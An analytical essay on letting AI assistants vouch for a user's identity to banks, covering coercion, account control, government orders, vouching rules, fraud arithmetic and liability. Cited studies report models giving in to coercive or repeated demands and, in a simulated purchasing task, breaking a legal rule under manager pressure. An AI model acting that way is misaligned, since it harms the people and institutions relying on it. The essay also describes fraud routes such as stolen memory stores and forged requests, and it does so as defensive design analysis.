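With the first detector, refusing after every alarm makes sense only if a coerced vouch does more than 250 times as much harm as turning away a willing user. It might do that much harm when a life's savings are at stake, but not when someone wants to get back into a forum. The 2% is probably too low, because many people who need a vouch have just lost a phone or a passport. The PIN does much better, as long as mistakes are rare. If willing users made mistakes as often as the voters in Boston did, the PIN would produce 10,000 false alarms.

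These figures also assume that a refusal helps the coerced user. It may get her hurt instead.

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) is the nearest experiment on coerced users. The researchers wrote to seven models as a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone, and asked for help with a letter apologising for refusing and promising to comply. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote a letter giving in to him in any of nine languages. The other five models wrote one in 30% of replies in English, 64% in Hindi and 80% in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted the request in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones.

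Of the replies that contained the letter, 67% also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control, manipulation or something similar, so a model that recognises coercion may still do what the coercer wants. The task was also easier than Ana's would be, because the woman explained her situation, which Ana could not do with someone reading over her shoulder. Every request in the test involved coercion, so the results don't show how often the models would suspect coercion where there was none.

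If Ana reveals that she is in danger, the assistant should not improvise. Chang and colleagues cite an expert review of four models' answers about abuse through technology, in which 60% of the answers lacked critical safety warnings. A question such as "Is someone forcing you to do this?" could be dangerous if the person coercing her can see the screen.

A safer policy would impose the same delay on every large transfer made soon after an account is recovered. Coerced users would gain time without having to signal, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess who is being coerced. Willing users would have to wait too, but the bank could tell them about the delay in advance, which it couldn't do with a secret refusal.

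### When someone else controls the account

If Ana's employer provides her assistant, an administrator may be able to read her chats and reset her password. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools among the ways other people can reach such conversations. The administrator could then request a vouch as Ana without pressuring the model.

Parents and partners often have similar access. In *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the records that Google keeps for account holders, two participants found the web history useful for monitoring their children. No participant reported using the logs to stalk anybody, but the researchers pointed out that someone who got into the account could. An assistant's memory would give that person far more information than a list of websites.

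Suppose the employer orders the assistant to confirm that Ana has agreed to a pay cut, instead of impersonating her. Whether the assistant would give in is partly an empirical question, but nobody seems to have tested it for vouching.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither threats nor offers of a tip made a meaningful difference to how well models answered difficult academic questions. That doesn't show how a threatened model would respond to a request it should refuse. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) is more relevant, because it measured how often eight models adopted an answer that a user kept pushing. Emotional appeals such as tears or anger worked no better than repetition: the models gave in 15.0% of the time when the user just repeated the answer, and 13.2% of the time when the user added emotional appeals. On questions of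 personal choice, at least 92% of each model's concessions began at the first push, so a limit on repeated demands would prevent few of them.

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in conversations where the user made the same demand four times. In one, the user wanted a doctor's note for a day when he had not been ill, and said his job depended on it. In another, the user wanted a reference letter signed with a former manager's name, and said she had agreed but was not answering. Both documents resemble a false vouch because a third party would rely on them.

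The models gave in during 22% of conversations in the first set of scenes and 34% in the second. These averages include scenes about arithmetic and reckless business plans, so they don't measure how often the models gave in over false documents. Newer models gave in less often. In the second set, the rate ranged from 7% for Anthropic's models to 58% for Meta's, so a bank relying on an assistant not to give in would need to know which model it was.

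Orders from a boss may be harder to resist than pleas from a user. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as the purchasing assistant of a simulated company. The model's instructions included a legal rule about buying from certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers then added pressures such as a manager's permission to ignore the rule or an employee's deadline. Depending on the model, the assistant complied with the law in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials.

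In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the legal rule it was breaking but found a reason to set it aside. An instruction such as "never vouch for an employee without her consent" could fail the same way.

The separate signing program can enforce this rule more reliably. If an employer manages the account, the program could refuse all vouches outside work. For a personal account, it could require a credential that neither an administrator nor the person who pays the bill can reset. That would stop an employer or a partner who pays for a family plan, but not a partner who makes Ana use the credential herself.

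Some people have good reasons to control someone else's account. A daughter may handle everything for a father with dementia, and his bank may have accepted her authority. The provider should let her request a vouch that identifies her as "his registered representative", instead of leaving her to take the quiz as if she were him. The bank would know who it was dealing with and could apply whatever limits the law places on her.

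### When a government makes the demand

A state can order a provider to hand over Ana's memories, which is the most familiar kind of order. It can also order the provider to stop vouching for her, or to vouch that somebody else is Ana.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but the third-party doctrine weakens this protection for information people have given to a company, because they are taken to have accepted the risk that the company will pass it on. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a customer had no protected expectation of privacy in his bank's records, and extended the reasoning to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court declined to apply the doctrine to a week of mobile phone location records, for which the police generally need a warrant.

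An assistant's memory resembles a bank record because Ana gave the information to a company, and location data because it reveals so much about her life. Lawyers can therefore argue from either line of cases. Gwern writes that the third-party doctrine "destroys all privacy rights" for ordinary cloud services, which is too strong after *Carpenter*. Gwern also notes that a model running at home keeps some Fourth Amendment protection. But a bank has the least reason to believe a vouch from a machine at home.

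Demands for AI records have already begun. Loeb & Loeb describe a warrant obtained by the US Department of Homeland Security in a child abuse case. An unidentified man had mentioned to an undercover agent that he discussed certain topics with a chatbot. The warrant required the AI company to search for prompts on those topics and identify the person who had written them. The company had to do much the same thing as an assistant that vouches, which is to work out who somebody is from what he has said, except that the user had not asked for it. Civil opponents can seek chats as well. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) passes on a Washington Post report about a growing number of Americans whose conversations with chatbots became public in court. (Whether a court should admit such records, or treat some as privileged, is a separate matter.)

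By contrast, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and people don't lose that protection by giving data to a company. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after police had asked an internet provider, without a court order, for the name of the subscriber behind an internet address. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it held that legally requiring a messaging service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken security for every user.

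The contrast is smaller than it looks, because European states can still obtain data under a clear law with proper safeguards. Ana also couldn't withhold her chats in either system simply by invoking the right against self-incrimination. According to Loeb & Loeb, the American protection does not cover the contents of voluntarily created documents, and the European court recognises a similar exception. Ana's location would mostly affect what the police must show to get the records.

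An order to vouch falsely would go further than a demand for records. In 2016, an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case when it found another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel a company to do this. Sealed hardware offers some protection, because the bank would reject a signing program that the provider had altered for the police. But it would not help if the provider obeyed an order to reset Ana's login, because an officer could then log in as her and use the unaltered program. A log of every vouch would let her discover this later, unless the officer could delete entries or a court had ordered the provider to hide them.

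A state has little need for a false vouch when it can give orders to Ana's bank directly. A false vouch is more useful for getting into an account with a foreign bank or website, which might not obey the state's orders.

Criminals can also pretend to be the state. The hackers who sent forged legal requests from police e-mail accounts wanted data, but once assistants can vouch for their users, criminals could use forged requests to seek control of someone's identity. The provider should confirm each request by calling the agency on a number it already has. It should also exclude logins and vouches from its fast procedure for emergencies, because police trying to find a kidnapped woman may urgently need her location but don't need to impersonate her.

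Cryptography cannot make a provider sign when a government forbids it, so an order to withhold a vouch is the hardest of the three to counter. To the bank, it looks the same as a technical fault.

### Whether the assistant may refuse

The objection to an assistant that can refuse to vouch is that it becomes a gatekeeper to its user's identity. If Ana's bank, landlord and doctor all rely on the assistant, whoever decides when it may vouch has power over her access to all of them. A provider that can refuse for her safety can also refuse because she is behind on her subscription, and "no statement" doesn't reveal the reason. Gwern's principles for a guardian angel go further and exclude any design that guides or controls the user in a way that doesn't derive from the user. Under them, it would be hard to justify an assistant that overruled Ana for her own good.

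The reply is that unconditional obedience doesn't protect Ana's independence if other people can give the orders. An assistant that cannot refuse would vouch for her while the robber was coercing her, and it would confirm that her partner was Ana once he knew her password.

Gwern would presumably answer that an assistant with Ana's values can tell when an instruction is not really hers. Under duress, though, her instructions conflict with her wishes, and the assistant may not be able to work out which to follow even if it knows her values. She doesn't want to give the man her savings, but she may want even less to be hit, in which case she would choose to have the assistant vouch for her immediately. If the assistant refuses, it risks her being injured because of a guess about what she wants.

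The better solution is for Ana to set limits while she is safe. She might decide that for 72 hours after any vouch, nobody can move more than €500 out of her account, and that raising the limit also takes 72 hours. The bank's software enforces this whether or not she is afraid, so the assistant never has to judge her state of mind. Shops use safes with time locks for the same reason. Ana can also truthfully tell the man that hurting her won't make the money come faster.

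The assistant can therefore decline to make a statement only when the checks fail or when a rule that Ana has accepted applies, and it should tell her when it declines. A secret refusal is acceptable only in response to a signal that she set up herself. Otherwise the assistant would be deceiving thousands of willing users, who couldn't appeal against a decision they didn't know about.

### Appeals and second routes

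The harm a refusal does depends mostly on what Ana can do next. If she can take a new passport to a branch, losing the vouch delays her by a few days. If the bank has closed its branches and accepts only vouches, whether she has an account depends on the assistant. A bank that accepts vouches should therefore keep at least one way to prove identity that doesn't involve the provider.

Ana also needs a way to appeal to a person at the provider. The reviewer should speak to her alone, and shouldn't use the account's usual e-mail address to arrange the conversation if somebody else may be reading it. An employer who manages the account shouldn't take part. It is hard to guarantee that she is alone on a video call, since the man could be standing behind the camera, so a serious case may need a visit to an office.

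Voting research offers another kind of second route for people who can never get away from the coercer. *TRIP* (Merino et al., 2022) describes a prototype registration system that issues real and fake voting credentials in a private booth. A voter under extreme coercion can assign her real vote to a proxy, such as a political party, and leave the booth with only fake credentials. Similarly, Ana could arrange that no vouch for her is valid unless her sister confirms it. A partner who controlled Ana's phone, passwords and memory store then couldn't get a valid vouch by coercing her alone. But the sister might be unreachable when Ana needed help, or might be the one coercing her. Requiring confirmation from any two of three named people would reduce both risks.

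### Cancelling a forced vouch

The vouch in the earlier example expires after five minutes, so by the time Ana is safe there is no vouch left to cancel. She instead needs to undo whatever the bank did because of it, such as changing her phone number or accepting a payment. She can do that only if the bank waits before making such actions final.

Some election systems, such as Estonia's, let a voter replace a coerced online vote by voting again later. *Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting* (2015) points out that this helps only if the coercer can't tell whether she has changed her vote. Merino and colleagues add that re-voting fails if the coercer can watch her, or keep her credentials or device, until voting closes.

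Both conditions are harder to meet at a bank. If Ana cancels the transfer on the second day, the man will notice that he hasn't been paid. The bank can give the same reason it gives when its fraud checks stop a transfer, and it can keep her cancellation out of the account history and the assistant's memory. He may suspect her anyway, so she should be able to choose when the cancellation takes effect. If she has flown home by then, his suspicion matters much less. If he lives with her, she may be safer letting the payment go through and claiming the money back later.

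A vindictive former partner could also abuse cancellation by cancelling Ana's genuine vouch and leaving her stranded. The bank should therefore let a cancellation freeze the disputed change without reversing anything, and require stronger proof before deciding whose version to believe. He could still freeze her account repeatedly, so after the first freeze the bank should require the stronger proof before it freezes anything again.

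Nothing can undo a disclosure. If the man used the session to copy three years of conversations, he will still have them even if the bank returns the money.

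## Deciding how much weight an institution should give a vouch

Before Ana is locked out, her bank has to decide what a vouch from her assistant may unlock. It can start from the rules governments already publish on when an institution may rely on one person's word about another's identity.

### The rules for human vouchers

The UK government's *How to create a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026) applies to certified identity services from the day version 1.0 of the UK's digital identity framework comes into force. It defines a vouch as a declaration that the voucher knows someone as the identity they claim. An earlier version, *How to accept a vouch as evidence of someone’s identity* (2020), gives the example of a practice nurse telling the receptionist that she recognises a patient who has no ID with her.

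The voucher must already know the person and must hold, or have retired from, a position on an official list that includes accountants, dentists and airline pilots. These positions were chosen because the people in them could lose their reputation or their job over a false vouch. Relatives, partners and people at the same address cannot vouch, and neither can anyone the service knows has given a false vouch in the past five years. The voucher can have known the person for any length of time, although someone who vouches for a British passport photo must have known the applicant for two years.

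The service taking the vouch first checks the voucher's own identity to at least medium confidence, the second of four levels. It warns the voucher that a deliberately false vouch could lead to a criminal conviction, and it photographs the person being identified. The voucher then signs and dates a declaration that, to the best of their knowledge, the details are accurate and represent that person.

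Under British rules, a vouch is fairly weak evidence. Identity evidence can score up to 4 for strength, but a vouch scores at most 1 if the service checked the voucher to medium confidence and at most 2 if it checked more thoroughly. A vouch never scores more than 1 as proof that the person present is the one described. Other services can accept the record for only six months.

Some financial institutions already use human vouching. According to a credit union's help page, *Identity verification through Vouchsafe if I don't have photo ID*, a customer can name a referee, who receives a link and must be over 18 and have valid ID. The page lists family members and close friends as suggested referees, whereas the government's guidance excludes relatives.

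The American rules set three identity assurance levels. At the first, a service checks that the claimed identity exists and gets some assurance that it belongs to the applicant. The second requires more evidence and stricter checks, and the third adds a meeting with a trained agent who collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint. NIST allows an "applicant reference" to vouch for someone at the first two levels. The reference must have passed identity proofing at or above the level the applicant is seeking. The service must record the reference's role and explain the legal liability that may follow.

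A "trusted referee", by contrast, is a person who works for the identity service, the relying party or a third party and decides cases that the normal process can't handle. Referees are trained to spot forged documents and signs of distress, confusion or coercion. So under the American rules, the person who speaks for the applicant does not decide whether to accept the evidence. An assistant that recognised Ana and also approved her recovery would be doing both jobs.

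NIST trusts knowledge questions less than it trusts people. A service may not use such questions to verify identity at any level, though it may use them in its fraud checks. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* gives the reasons for withdrawing them as authenticators: the answers are often private but not secret, people use the same ones on several sites, and a service often has to store them in readable form so that "Central High" can match "Central High School". An assistant that asks new questions avoids only the problem of reused answers. Software that accepts paraphrases, as Chan and Chan's does, still needs the correct answer in readable form.

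### An assistant under the same rules

The table applies the British conditions to Ana's assistant, with one detail from NIST.

| Condition for a human voucher | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Is an individual who can recognise the person | It is a program, and nobody has measured how well it recognises users |
| Already knows the person | It has three years of conversation, if the same person typed all of it |
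| Has a verified identity | NIST's identity proofing covers only natural persons |
| Holds a position of authority | It has no job or reputation to lose |
| Is not a relative, partner or housemate | It meets the wording, but its provider earns money from the user |
| Has given no known false vouch in five years | It would probably fail within days, since one model serves millions of people |
| Knows the penalty for lying | No court can punish it |
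| Signs a declaration about the person's identity | Its signing program can sign a narrower statement |
| Takes part while the service photographs the person | It could, but the bank could then compare the photograph with its own records |

The provider can't solve this by vouching in its own name. The British guidance allows only individuals to vouch, because an organisation's staff may not be able to recognise the person. That concern applies here, since nobody at the provider has met Ana.

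It isn't clear what the bank would be checking if it tried to verify the assistant. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes AI agents as having no legal personhood, only an identity delegated by a person or organisation. Anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, and its instructions and tools can change while the weights stay the same. A bank that approved Ana's assistant in March might receive a vouch from a very different one in June. *SoulAuth* would give a long-lived AI one identity that survives such changes, but the bank still wouldn't know how well the new version recognises Ana.

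The lack of a penalty matters more, because the British system relies on the threat of one. A dentist who lies for a friend risks being convicted and losing their career. With an AI assistant, only the provider can face similar pressure, and it has a commercial reason to set the pass mark too low. A user it wrongly refuses may cancel her subscription, while the loss from a wrong acceptance falls first on a bank or on somebody who may never learn what happened.

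A bank can partly correct for this by keeping its own count of vouches that proved false. NIST recommends that relying parties share the results of their fraud investigations with identity services. Peter Horadan, chief executive of the identity company Vouched, has proposed that services report on AI agents to an impartial rating authority, according to Biometric Update's *A world of powerful AI Agents needs new identity framework*. His company would benefit from such a scheme, but published error rates would be more useful to a bank than a provider's assurances.

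Existing rules have a place for some of the information an assistant holds. The British system includes an "activity history" check on whether an identity has existed over time, and a vouch can support that check while other evidence covers the rest. NIST recommends that services consider how long a phone or e-mail account has existed. A signed statement that Ana's account is three years old would suit either purpose better than a statement that she is Ana, although the account a bot ran for three years as Marta, a fictional nurse, would pass too. The British guidance does not let a service use a vouch for the separate check on whether an identity is at high risk of fraud.

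### Ten thousand recovery requests

Ana's bank isn't a federal agency, so it can choose whether to follow NIST. Suppose it accepts anyone who passes the five-question memory test, with the pass rates from the earlier example. Suppose it also receives 10,000 recovery requests a year, 100 of them fraudulent. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Who asks | Requests | Chance of passing | Accepted |
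|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers | 9,900 | 91.9% | 9,094 |
| Strangers | 70 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| People close to the customer | 20 | 52.8% | 10.6 |
| Holders of a copied memory store | 10 | 91.9% | 9.2 |

About 20 impostors get in, and nearly all are either close to the customer or have a copy of the memory. The test already stops almost every stranger, so making the questions harder for strangers to guess would help very little. The bank also refuses about 806 genuine customers, or ten for every impostor it stops.

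About 0.22% of accepted requests are fraudulent (20.2 ÷ 9,114). Multiplying this rate by the amount an impostor could take gives the expected loss per accepted request, which is about $0.11 when $50 is at stake and $111 when $50,000 is. The same vouch can therefore be good enough to restore a shopping account but not a savings account.

To set a limit, the bank has to compare the loss with the cost of an alternative. If a staff review cost $25 and caught every remaining impostor, it would pay for itself on requests above about $11,300. Real reviewers miss some impostors, which raises that figure. But the $111 leaves out what a victim suffers beyond the stolen money, which is a reason to set the limit lower.

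These results depend heavily on the share of requests that are fraudulent. Earlier examples assumed that one in five callers with Ana's story was a fraud, since fraudsters often claim to have lost their phone and passport abroad. At that rate, 2,000 of the 10,000 requests would be fraudulent, and with the same mix of impostors, the expected loss at $50,000 would rise to about $2,600 per accepted request.

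The mix would probably get worse once fraudsters learned how the bank decides. Strangers fail the test, so they would have a reason to buy stolen memory stores. If half of the 70 strangers did so, the number of successful impostors would rise from 20 to 52, and the expected loss at $50,000 would rise to $285. A bank that raised its limits based on its first-year fraud rate could lose much more than it expected in the second year.

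### When one theft defeats both tests

Adding a check of Ana's writing style looks like an easy improvement. At the error rates from the podcast study, the genuine user is about three times as likely as a stranger to pass. After the memory test, the bank's odds that an accepted customer is genuine are 450 to 1, so multiplying by 3 gives 1,350 to 1.

That multiplication assumes an impostor who passes the quiz is no more likely than other impostors to pass the style check. But nearly half of those who pass the quiz have copied Ana's memory store, which also contains the writing they need to train an imitator. The table shows what happens if impostors with a successful imitator pass the style check 75% of the time, as often as a genuine customer, and all other impostors pass 25% of the time.

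| Tests and imitators | Genuine customers accepted | Impostors accepted | Odds that an accepted customer is genuine | Expected loss at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz alone | 9,094 | 20.2 | 450 to 1 | $111 |
| Quiz and style, nobody imitates well | 6,820 | 5.1 | 1,350 to 1 | $37 |
| Quiz and style, holders of a copy imitate well | 6,820 | 9.6 | 707 to 1 | $71 |
| Quiz and style, people close to the user do too | 6,820 | 14.9 | 457 to 1 | $109 |

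The last row is plausible because a partner has years of messages from Ana on his own phone. In that case the style check gains the bank almost nothing and turns away another 2,270 genuine customers.

A password helps more, since it isn't in the memory store unless Ana wrote it there. If half of the impostors close to a customer know the password and one in a hundred of the others does, only about five impostors pass both the quiz and the password check. The bank would lose only customers who had forgotten their passwords. A vouch should therefore report which separate checks the user passed, because a single combined score hides whether the checks could all fail together.

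The bank may also learn later that an identity check was worthless. Britain's *How to prove and verify someone's identity* notes that confidence in an identity can fall when a service finds out that the evidence was lost or stolen when it was checked. If the provider discovers that someone copied memory stores in May, it should tell every bank that has accepted a vouch for an affected user since then.

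### Other ways back into the account

A vouch is worth having only if it does something the alternatives can't. Passkeys are the simplest alternative. Ana's device holds a private key and the bank holds the matching public key. When she logs in, the bank sends a random number and her device signs it. The signature is valid only for the bank's real web address, so a fake site gets nothing useful. Stealing Ana's diary or imitating her cleverly doesn't help an attacker either.

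But if Ana loses her phone, she also loses the passkey on it, unless she can restore a synchronised copy through her Apple or Google account. Authsignal, which sells authentication software, argues that logging in is largely a solved problem and that account recovery is now the weak point. It has a commercial reason to think so, but Ana's case supports it. According to IDPro, a professional body for digital identity, a Reddit user who loses the password, the backup codes and the second factor loses the account for good. That rule is defensible for a discussion forum, but hardly for an account that holds someone's savings.

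NIST sets out several routes to recovery. For an account that normally requires two factors, the customer can do any of the following:

- provide two recovery codes from different sources, such as one she printed earlier and one the service sends her
- provide one recovery code and a factor she still has, such as her password
- repeat the identity proofing

A recovery contact is someone the customer has named in advance to receive a recovery code for her. Ana's sister could get the code by text message and read it to Ana over the phone, and Ana could then use it with her password to get back in. NIST lets the service keep such a code valid for a day longer than usual, to give the contact time to reach her. The sister doesn't have to give a written judgment, and she knows Ana's voice. A convincing fake of that voice might fool her, but an impostor would also need the password. NIST's list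 of recovery methods for two-factor accounts doesn't include an assistant's vouch.

Repeating the identity check may not be hard. If the bank kept a copy of Ana's passport from when she opened the account, NIST allows it to compare her face with that copy without asking for the passport again, though the hotel computer would need a camera. NIST warns that attackers can feed forged video into the connection in every form of remote proofing, so the bank also has to test for that.

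A government-backed digital identity wallet would let Ana prove her legal name, which her assistant can't do. The EU's revised eIDAS regulation requires each member state to offer its residents and citizens a wallet app by the end of 2026, and banks will have to accept it about a year later. However, the wallet is normally kept on a phone. If that was the phone she lost, she has to enrol again, which may be slow without her passport.

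Tobin South, a co-author of the personhood credential proposal, told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the credential proves someone is human without revealing anything else about them. Getting one involves an offline step, such as appearing in person, that an AI cannot perform. If each person could get only one, running hundreds of invented customers like Marta would be much harder. The credential wouldn't help the bank tell Ana from a thief, though, since both are human.

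In signed delegation, the user makes a statement about the assistant, which is the reverse of a vouch. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several such systems. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol shows a merchant which agent it is dealing with. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the owner must pass a biometric check on the device before the software signs a permission with the owner's key. Ana no longer has her key, so she can't sign a new permission.

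Ana could have signed a permission before travelling that might let her assistant ask the bank to freeze her cards or send up to €300 to her hotel. That would be useful, but the assistant would still have to know that the person asking for the money was Ana. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against a related mistake, in which a service treats proof of the user's identity as permission for whatever the agent does next.

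| Method | What Ana needs | Main weakness in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Spare passkey | A second device or security key | She had to pack it |
| Recovery contact | Her sister and her password | The sister may be unreachable |
| Repeated identity check | A camera and a photo on the bank's file | Forged video |
| EU wallet | The device that holds it | Lost with the phone |
| Personhood credential | The credential | Doesn't identify her |
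| Delegation signed earlier | A limited permission on file | Someone must still recognise her |
| Assistant's vouch | An assistant she registered with the bank | Her partner, or anyone with a copy of her memories |

Like every method that works for Ana, the vouch requires some preparation. If she has to contact the bank before her trip to register her assistant, she could register her sister as a recovery contact in the same few minutes. The vouch is most useful when a customer has nobody to register, or as an additional check when the recovery contact may be the impostor.

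### Signing in with an assistant account

OpenAI already makes one kind of statement about its users to other companies. *Sign in with ChatGPT* describes a button that lets people use their ChatGPT account to create or sign in to accounts on other services. The initial partners include Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. Most of the partners listed make tools for office work or programming, and none is a bank.

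When a user signs in to a partner company's service through OpenAI, the partner receives the user's name, e-mail address and profile picture if there is one. OpenAI states that signing in does not share conversations or memory. Google shares the same three items when people use its sign-in button. In both cases, the other company learns that the user logged in, but receives no vouch based on an assistant's memory of them.

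A bank could build on it, but it would have to link the customer's ChatGPT and bank accounts while the customer was fully logged in to both. A matching e-mail address isn't enough. SoulAuth's designers say that in identity systems generally, similar names or addresses in two places do not prove that they belong to one person. The link would also give ChatGPT access to the bank, because ChatGPT can log in to a partner's service and carry out tasks there as the user (Vaughan, 2026, *Sign in with ChatGPT*). A thief in Ana's ChatGPT account might then reach her bank without asking for a vouch at all.

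According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app that a user has connected may receive relevant memories when the settings permit it. These memories are meant to help the app do its job, and they don't verify who is typing. Sharing them also creates more places where someone could steal the answers to an identity quiz.

Anthropic is more restrictive about logins. Its *Log in to your Claude account* says the company prefers makers of outside tools to connect with API keys, which identify a paying developer account. But Anthropic has begun to check some users' legal identity. *Identity verification on Claude* says a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to the outside company Persona, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic promises to use the result only to confirm who the user is and to meet its legal and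 safety obligations, and not to share it with anyone else unless the law requires it.

An assistant's provider may know a user's legal identity from a passport and still decline to tell a bank. If Anthropic changed that policy and Ana agreed, it could state that she had shown her passport in March and had just logged in. That statement would be better evidence than any quiz about a flat, and it wouldn't depend on the assistant's memory. British guidance already lets one organisation reuse another's identity checks.

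### People without documents

The strongest argument for vouching is that it could help people for whom most of these alternatives fail. The UK vouching guidance is partly meant for people who have no passport or driving licence, or who are missing from official and commercial records. NIST's list of people who may need a trusted referee includes homeless people, disaster victims, older people and those without a bank account. Someone who lost her papers in a fire may still be able to reach an assistant she has used for years.

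But such a person usually lacks proof of a legal identity, which an assistant can't supply. In a better example from the British guidance, Fairouz wants to open a bank account and asks her social worker to vouch for her. The social worker has met her and can confirm her details by phone. Most of that vouch's value comes from outside any conversation with a computer.

An assistant could help Fairouz after she opens the account. Suppose she loses her phone twice in a year, as someone without a safe place to keep things easily might. The social worker has changed jobs, and Fairouz has no relative to name as a recovery contact. Her assistant could support her claim that she is the person who opened the account, and with a balance of $50, the expected loss from relying on the vouch would be small. The other methods work badly in this situation, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the vouch because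 it can't protect a large balance.

People without documents often lack a long AI history too. Someone who can't keep a phone will find it hard to keep one account for three years. A family that shares a phone may also share an assistant, whose memory then mixes several people and can't identify any of them. Others have too short a history because they are young, can't pay for a subscription, distrust the companies or delete their chats. A system that began as a way to help Fairouz could end up serving mainly people like Ana, who have other options.

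The test also refuses some groups far more often than others. Suppose that 5% of the bank's genuine customers have a memory problem or an injury that lowers their chance of answering each question correctly from 0.9 to 0.6. About 328 of these 495 people fail, compared with 766 of the other 9,405, so this 5% accounts for 30% of the wrongful refusals. The bank would miss this if it checked only its average false rejection rate.

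Banks should therefore never treat the lack of a vouch as a warning sign. This may be hard to guarantee once vouches become common, because a fraud-detection program trained on past cases could learn to rate customers without one as riskier, even if no one intended it. The bank would have to exclude whether a customer has a vouch from the program's inputs and compare refusal rates between groups. It would also have to keep paying for staff who can deal with people individually, even though the main commercial attraction of automatic vouches is needing fewer such staff.

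### Who pays for a wrong vouch

Suppose the bank accepts a vouch for Ana, but the person at the keyboard is a thief who takes $50,000. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. But ordinary contract, negligence and payment law still apply to the companies involved.

Ana should not bear the loss unless she took part in the fraud. She had no say in the pass mark and couldn't inspect the software. Under EU payment law, a bank normally has to refund a payment its customer didn't authorise. If the bank failed to require strong authentication, the customer pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently. A contract between Ana and her provider shouldn't undo that protection by making her responsible for every vouch given in her name.

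The bank should pay Ana first, since it chose to rely on the vouch and decided how much money the vouch could unlock. It can also do the most to limit the damage. *Provable Authority* describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a per-transaction limit and a total limit, and reserves the amount before the action proceeds. A bank could enforce Ana's own limit on transfers after a recovery in the same way.

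The bank's right to then recover the money from the provider should depend on what went wrong. If the provider published an honest error rate and this was one of the expected errors, the bank should bear the loss, because it knowingly took that risk. The provider should pay if its statement was untrue or its work careless. For example, it may have reported a password check that never took place, or known for a week that someone had copied Ana's memory store. Each vouch would need a stored record of the checks behind it, or the two companies could never settle who should bear the loss.

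One model is the EU's eIDAS regulation, which makes companies that provide trust services, such as electronic signatures, liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently. It presumes that providers with the highest official status are at fault unless they prove otherwise. Providers can limit their liability by telling customers in advance what the service should not be used for. A signed vouch might fall under these rules as an electronic attestation of a person's attributes, though that is untested.

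An alternative is to make the provider pay for every false vouch, even when the provider wasn't careless. This would give it a strong reason to improve the test. With the figures above, covering losses of up to $500 would cost the provider about $1.11 per accepted request, which it could add to its fee. Covering losses of up to $50,000 would cost about $111, and few banks would pay that to restore one account. Full liability would also encourage the provider to refuse anyone whose case looked unusual, probably including Fairouz.

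A capped guarantee is more sensible for small sums, with the provider liable above the cap only if it was at fault. The bank should pay the provider the same fee whether the user passes or fails, because a fee for each successful vouch would reward leniency. It should also send the provider details of every false vouch so that the provider can correct its published error rates.

None of this compensates the 806 genuine customers who fail the test. Most of them lose a few days, which is too little to sue over and hard to put a price on. The bank saves money by having software handle the other 9,094, and it could spend some of that on staff to answer the phone.

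## Deciding what a court should make of an assistant's word

A bank can limit what a vouch unlocks and absorb the occasional loss, but a criminal court has to decide what the defendant did on a particular evening. Suppose $50,000 leaves Ana's account at 9.40 p.m. She reports a theft, and the bank refunds her. American prosecutors later charge her with inventing the theft and sending the money to herself. Ana says that at 9.40 she was at home asking her assistant to halve a recipe, and that somebody else made the transfer from a computer across town.

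Her lawyer could offer the court the stored message about the recipe, the assistant's conclusion that Ana typed it, or the assistant's answers to new questions about that evening.

| Evidence | Is it authentic? | Is it hearsay? | Must it meet the standard for experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored message: "Halve this recipe" | The provider can certify the copy, but not who typed it | Only if it asserts something and a party offers it as true | No |
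| Conclusion: "Ana typed this" | The provider can certify that its system produced it | Probably not, because no person stated it | Yes if an expert relies on it, otherwise unclear |
| New answer: "Ana never mentioned a transfer" | Someone has to show which system answered, and from what memory | Only where it repeats what a person said | As for the conclusion |

### The stored messages

Authenticity is the easiest test to pass. In American federal courts, the side offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side claims. An employee of the provider can sign a certificate stating that the system recorded the message in the normal way and that the copy's hash matches the original's. To show that Ana typed the message, her lawyer would need more evidence, such as a login with her security key or a detail that few other people knew. Lawyers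 have long needed similar evidence to show who wrote an e-mail.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true. The federal rules generally exclude it because the other side can't question the speaker. They define a statement as something a person asserts. "Halve this recipe" is an instruction, not an assertion, so Ana's lawyer can use it to show that somebody was using her account. The time on the message comes from a computer, not a person. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017), the leading article on such evidence, opens with the case of a man who claimed that border officers had arrested him on the Mexican side. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which put a marker north of the border. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, but would have been if a person had placed it by hand.

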